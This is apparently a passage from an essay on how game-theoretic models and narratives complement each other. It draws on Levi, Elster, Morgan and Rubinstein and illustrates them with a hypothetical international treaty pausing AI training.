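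A standard payoff matrix gives each player one set of preferences, but the events of a story can change what people want. Margaret Levi's contribution to *Analytic Narratives* uses such a change to explain why several Western states stopped letting men buy their way out of military service in the nineteenth century. As Mongin summarises it, armies and governments came to want more troops, the middle class switched its alliance from the traditional elites to the workers, and people developed a stronger taste for equality. Historians had credited democracy and military efficiency, but some of the reforms came before universal suffrage and others after it, and a professional army would have been more efficient still. A game that kept the original preferences throughout would leave out the cause Levi identifies.

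The same thing could happen during a pause. Officials might build careers on the treaty, and the public might come to see Leader as its guardian, so that Leader's payoff from breaking it falls by 0.5 for each year it has lasted. After five years, an unpunished breakout is worth 5.5 instead of 8, less than the 6 from complying. If Rival's threat is credible for those five years and then lapses, the treaty survives, whereas with fixed payoffs it would collapse as soon as the threat lapsed.

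Fear can also fade. A president who has just lived through several accidents might value loss of control at −20, which makes an unpunished breakout worth only 4. If ten years without an accident raise that figure to −5, the breakout is worth 7, and it takes a threat to keep her in the treaty. A Rival that expects this will want strong inspections and penalties in place early, while Leader is still frightened enough to agree to them.

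An analyst can fix this by giving each period its own payoffs and naming the event that changes them. But this also makes it easy to defend any story, since the author can always claim that someone's preferences changed. Levi's explanation is stronger because she ties the new preferences to a visible shift in political alliances. A scenario's author could do something similar by showing the elections, protests or new officials that changed a government's preferences.

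### Focal points and shared history

Some games have several equilibria that are equally good for everyone. For example, a serious accident might happen while the hotline is down, so that Leader and Rival must each decide alone whether to halt all AI training or only the largest projects. If they make the same choice, the pause holds and each gets 3. Otherwise, each suspects the other of cheating and gets 1. Both matching choices are equilibria, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either. If the two governments chose at random, they would match only half the time.

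Schelling's answer was that people look for a *focal point*, an option that stands out to everyone involved. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer illustrate this with Ken Binmore's story of two saboteurs separated while parachuting into enemy territory. Each has to guess where the other will go, and their map helps them both settle on the bridge. A table that called the places "row 1" and "row 2" would remove the only useful clue. Similarly, if Leader and Rival both halted all training after an earlier accident, each will probably expect the other to do so again. An author can mention that earlier halt to explain why the governments' choices match, but if a translator deletes it as background, the match will look like luck.

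A shared history can help players choose between equilibria, but it can't make a joint pause stable in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A clue about which equilibrium to choose may also seem obvious to the author but not to both governments. The best fix is to write the clue next to the payoff matrix and ask people who know each country, separately, which option they expect that country to choose.

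### Order and pace

Trust usually grows through a series of events, and their order can decide whether a pause holds. Take an assurance game in which A should pause only if it is more than 75 per cent confident that B will. A starts out thinking that B is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable B will pause and always keeps small agreements, while an unreliable B will race and keeps half of them. After B has kept two agreements, A's confidence that B will pause has risen from 50 to 80 per cent, so A pauses. If the same two agreements come due after A has to decide, its confidence is still 50 per cent and it races.

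A game tree can include this if A's beliefs change along the way. But the analyst also has to ask whether an unreliable B would keep small promises to win A's trust before the big decision. If it always would, A learns nothing about B's reliability from two kept promises. So the early agreements have to be ones that an unreliable B would lose a lot by keeping.

Game trees show the order of events but usually not their speed. The branch on which Rival strikes looks the same whether its government has a year to decide or a weekend. If Leader can finish its project six weeks after the inspectors find it, and Rival's government needs eight weeks to agree on a strike, that branch can't happen. Leader then breaks out even though Rival would prefer to strike. Writing dates on the tree is a simple way to catch this problem. A very fast crisis may also leave no time for the reasoning that the game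 assumes, so the analyst should ask what plans the government had already made.

### Elster and the analytic narratives

Repairs like these can make a model more realistic, but some critics doubt the whole approach. In *Rational Choice History: A Case of Excessive Ambition* (2000), a review of *Analytic Narratives*, Elster attacked the book's commitment to rational choice theory, which explains events by assuming that people choose the best means to their ends. The political economist Mark Pennington, interviewing him in the Governance Podcast's *Don't Look for Big Pictures*, described the complaint as being about "retrofit models", in which scholars pick the history to fit the explanation. In *Excessive Ambitions* (2009), Elster extended his criticism to economics after the financial crisis. He argued that real people are less sophisticated than the models assume, and that it doesn't help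 to say they behave as if they were rational.

Bates and his four co-authors defended the book in 2000 against three other critics, Daniel Carpenter, Sunita Parikh and Theda Skocpol, and much of their defence also applies to Elster's complaint. They said their chapters showed that models could organise the story of particular events, but conceded that the chapters did little to establish how anyone could do the same for other events. They also accepted that an explicit model leaves less room for detail. But they argued that every narrative rests on some view of what mattered most, and that a model makes that view easier to criticise.

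Bates and colleagues use the example of the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which involved a conflict over taxation, a new heir to the throne, a threat to the political rights of most of the elite, and the marriage of the king's possible successor to William of Orange. Jean-Laurent Rosenthal's model covers only the conflict over taxation. Bates and colleagues admit that without William's claim to the throne, England might well have had a Catholic absolute monarch. They still put taxation first because it explains what two of the main actors wanted. James II tampered with Parliament to gain financial independence, and William intervened because he needed British money for his coming war with Louis XIV.

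That is a reasonable defence of a simple model, but it doesn't answer the charge of retrofitting. *History, Analytic Narratives and the Rules-in-Equilibrium View of Institutions* (Hédoin, 2017) comes closer to answering it. Hédoin accepts that a researcher can't observe beliefs and intentions directly, but thinks the researcher can infer them from extensive knowledge of the period. Going back and forth between story and model also need not be circular, because the model has further implications that the researcher can compare with the facts. For example, the researcher can change one number in the model and see what else should have happened.

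Elster's objection is harder to answer when the story is about the future, because nobody has extensive knowledge of a crisis in 2030. But the analyst can check the game's further implications against the rest of the scenario. In the game with a credible strike, the treaty holds only while inspectors detect more than a third of breakouts. If a later chapter introduces a technique for hiding datacentres from nearly all inspections, and the pause continues anyway, either the game or the chapter is wrong. The chapter is a fairer test than the events the analyst used to build the game, because its author didn't write it to fit the game.

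### Why a table still needs its story

Philosophers and historians of economics have asked what stories do for games, as well as what games do for stories. Morgan (2007), in *The curious case of the prisoner's dilemma*, was at first sceptical about the stories that economists attach to that game, because their endings were fixed in advance. Once somebody calls a situation a prisoner's dilemma, the story has to end with the players defecting. But she then noticed that much of the game is in the text. We can't learn from the numbers alone that the players can't collaborate, that they move at the same time, or that they reason as economists assume. In a later chapter, *Model Situations, Typical Cases, and Exemplary Narratives* (2012), she calls the prisoners "two thin model men" in a small model world.

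Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer agree that a game needs a story, but think Morgan gives the mathematics too little credit. They argue that game theory supplies several tests and the story gives a reason for choosing one. With its original payoffs, the treaty story passes the Nash test but fails subgame perfection, which is stricter. The president's advisers have already estimated the odds of detection and of losing control, so they would surely ask whether Rival would really strike, and the stricter test suits them. If the president had decided alone, overnight, and taken the warning at face value, the Nash test might describe her better.

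In another example, the chain store game, Selten wrote that he would fight the early competitors himself and that he had met nobody who would follow backward induction. An analyst who keeps only the game tree loses the grounds for such a judgement, which are in the story. Mongin similarly thinks that in history the narrative is part of the explanation as well as a source of facts to test it against.

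Rubinstein goes further and treats the model itself as a story. The assumptions are its beginning, the result is a possible ending, and the mathematics connects them. He thinks models can be interesting, realistic or beautiful, but not right or wrong, and that they don't have to predict anything or be tested empirically. In *Models in Economics*, Ingrao finds it paradoxical that economists hold this view while also claiming the status of a hard science.

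Rubinstein's view is attractive for a model meant only to clarify an idea, but it doesn't suit someone who uses a game to argue that a real treaty would hold, because that claim can be false. *Game-theoretic models, stories, and their assessment* offers a more useful view for such cases, which is that a story connects the abstract game to the world, and people can judge, partly by intuition, whether it does so well. If the story of Leader and Rival describes two real governments badly, we learn little about them from the game, even if every calculation is correct.

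### What compression is good for

A payoff matrix's lack of detail is also useful. Robert Aumann compared building a game to making art in a medium that resists the artist, who then has to decide exactly what to express. An author can write "Leader breaks the treaty" without deciding who in Leader does it, but a modeller has to name the player and may then notice that the laboratory and the government want different things.

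Compression also makes disagreements more specific. Two readers might both call the treaty unrealistic, one because Rival would never dare to bomb Leader and the other because inspectors would miss the project. In the game, the first reader claims that a strike is worth less than 1.6 to Rival, and the second that inspectors catch fewer than a third of breakouts. Better inspectors would address only the second objection. Mistakes are also much easier to spot in a table of numbers than in prose, such as the apparently reversed payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's table.

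A game can also show which details of a story don't matter. Rubinstein compares good models to Chekhov's rule that a rifle hanging on the wall in the first act must go off later or be taken down. In the treaty story, the pause is worth 6 to Rival, but that number doesn't affect the result. Rival chooses only after a breakout, when the pause is already over, so its choice depends on how it compares a strike with acquiescence. Showing how much Rival's people value the pause would therefore not make its threat more credible.

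The same detail does matter if inspectors sometimes raise false alarms, because striking a Leader that has kept the treaty destroys a pause that Rival values. With a strike worth 3, Rival must be 68 per cent sure of a report before striking if it values the pause at 6, but only 42 per cent sure if it values the pause at 4.
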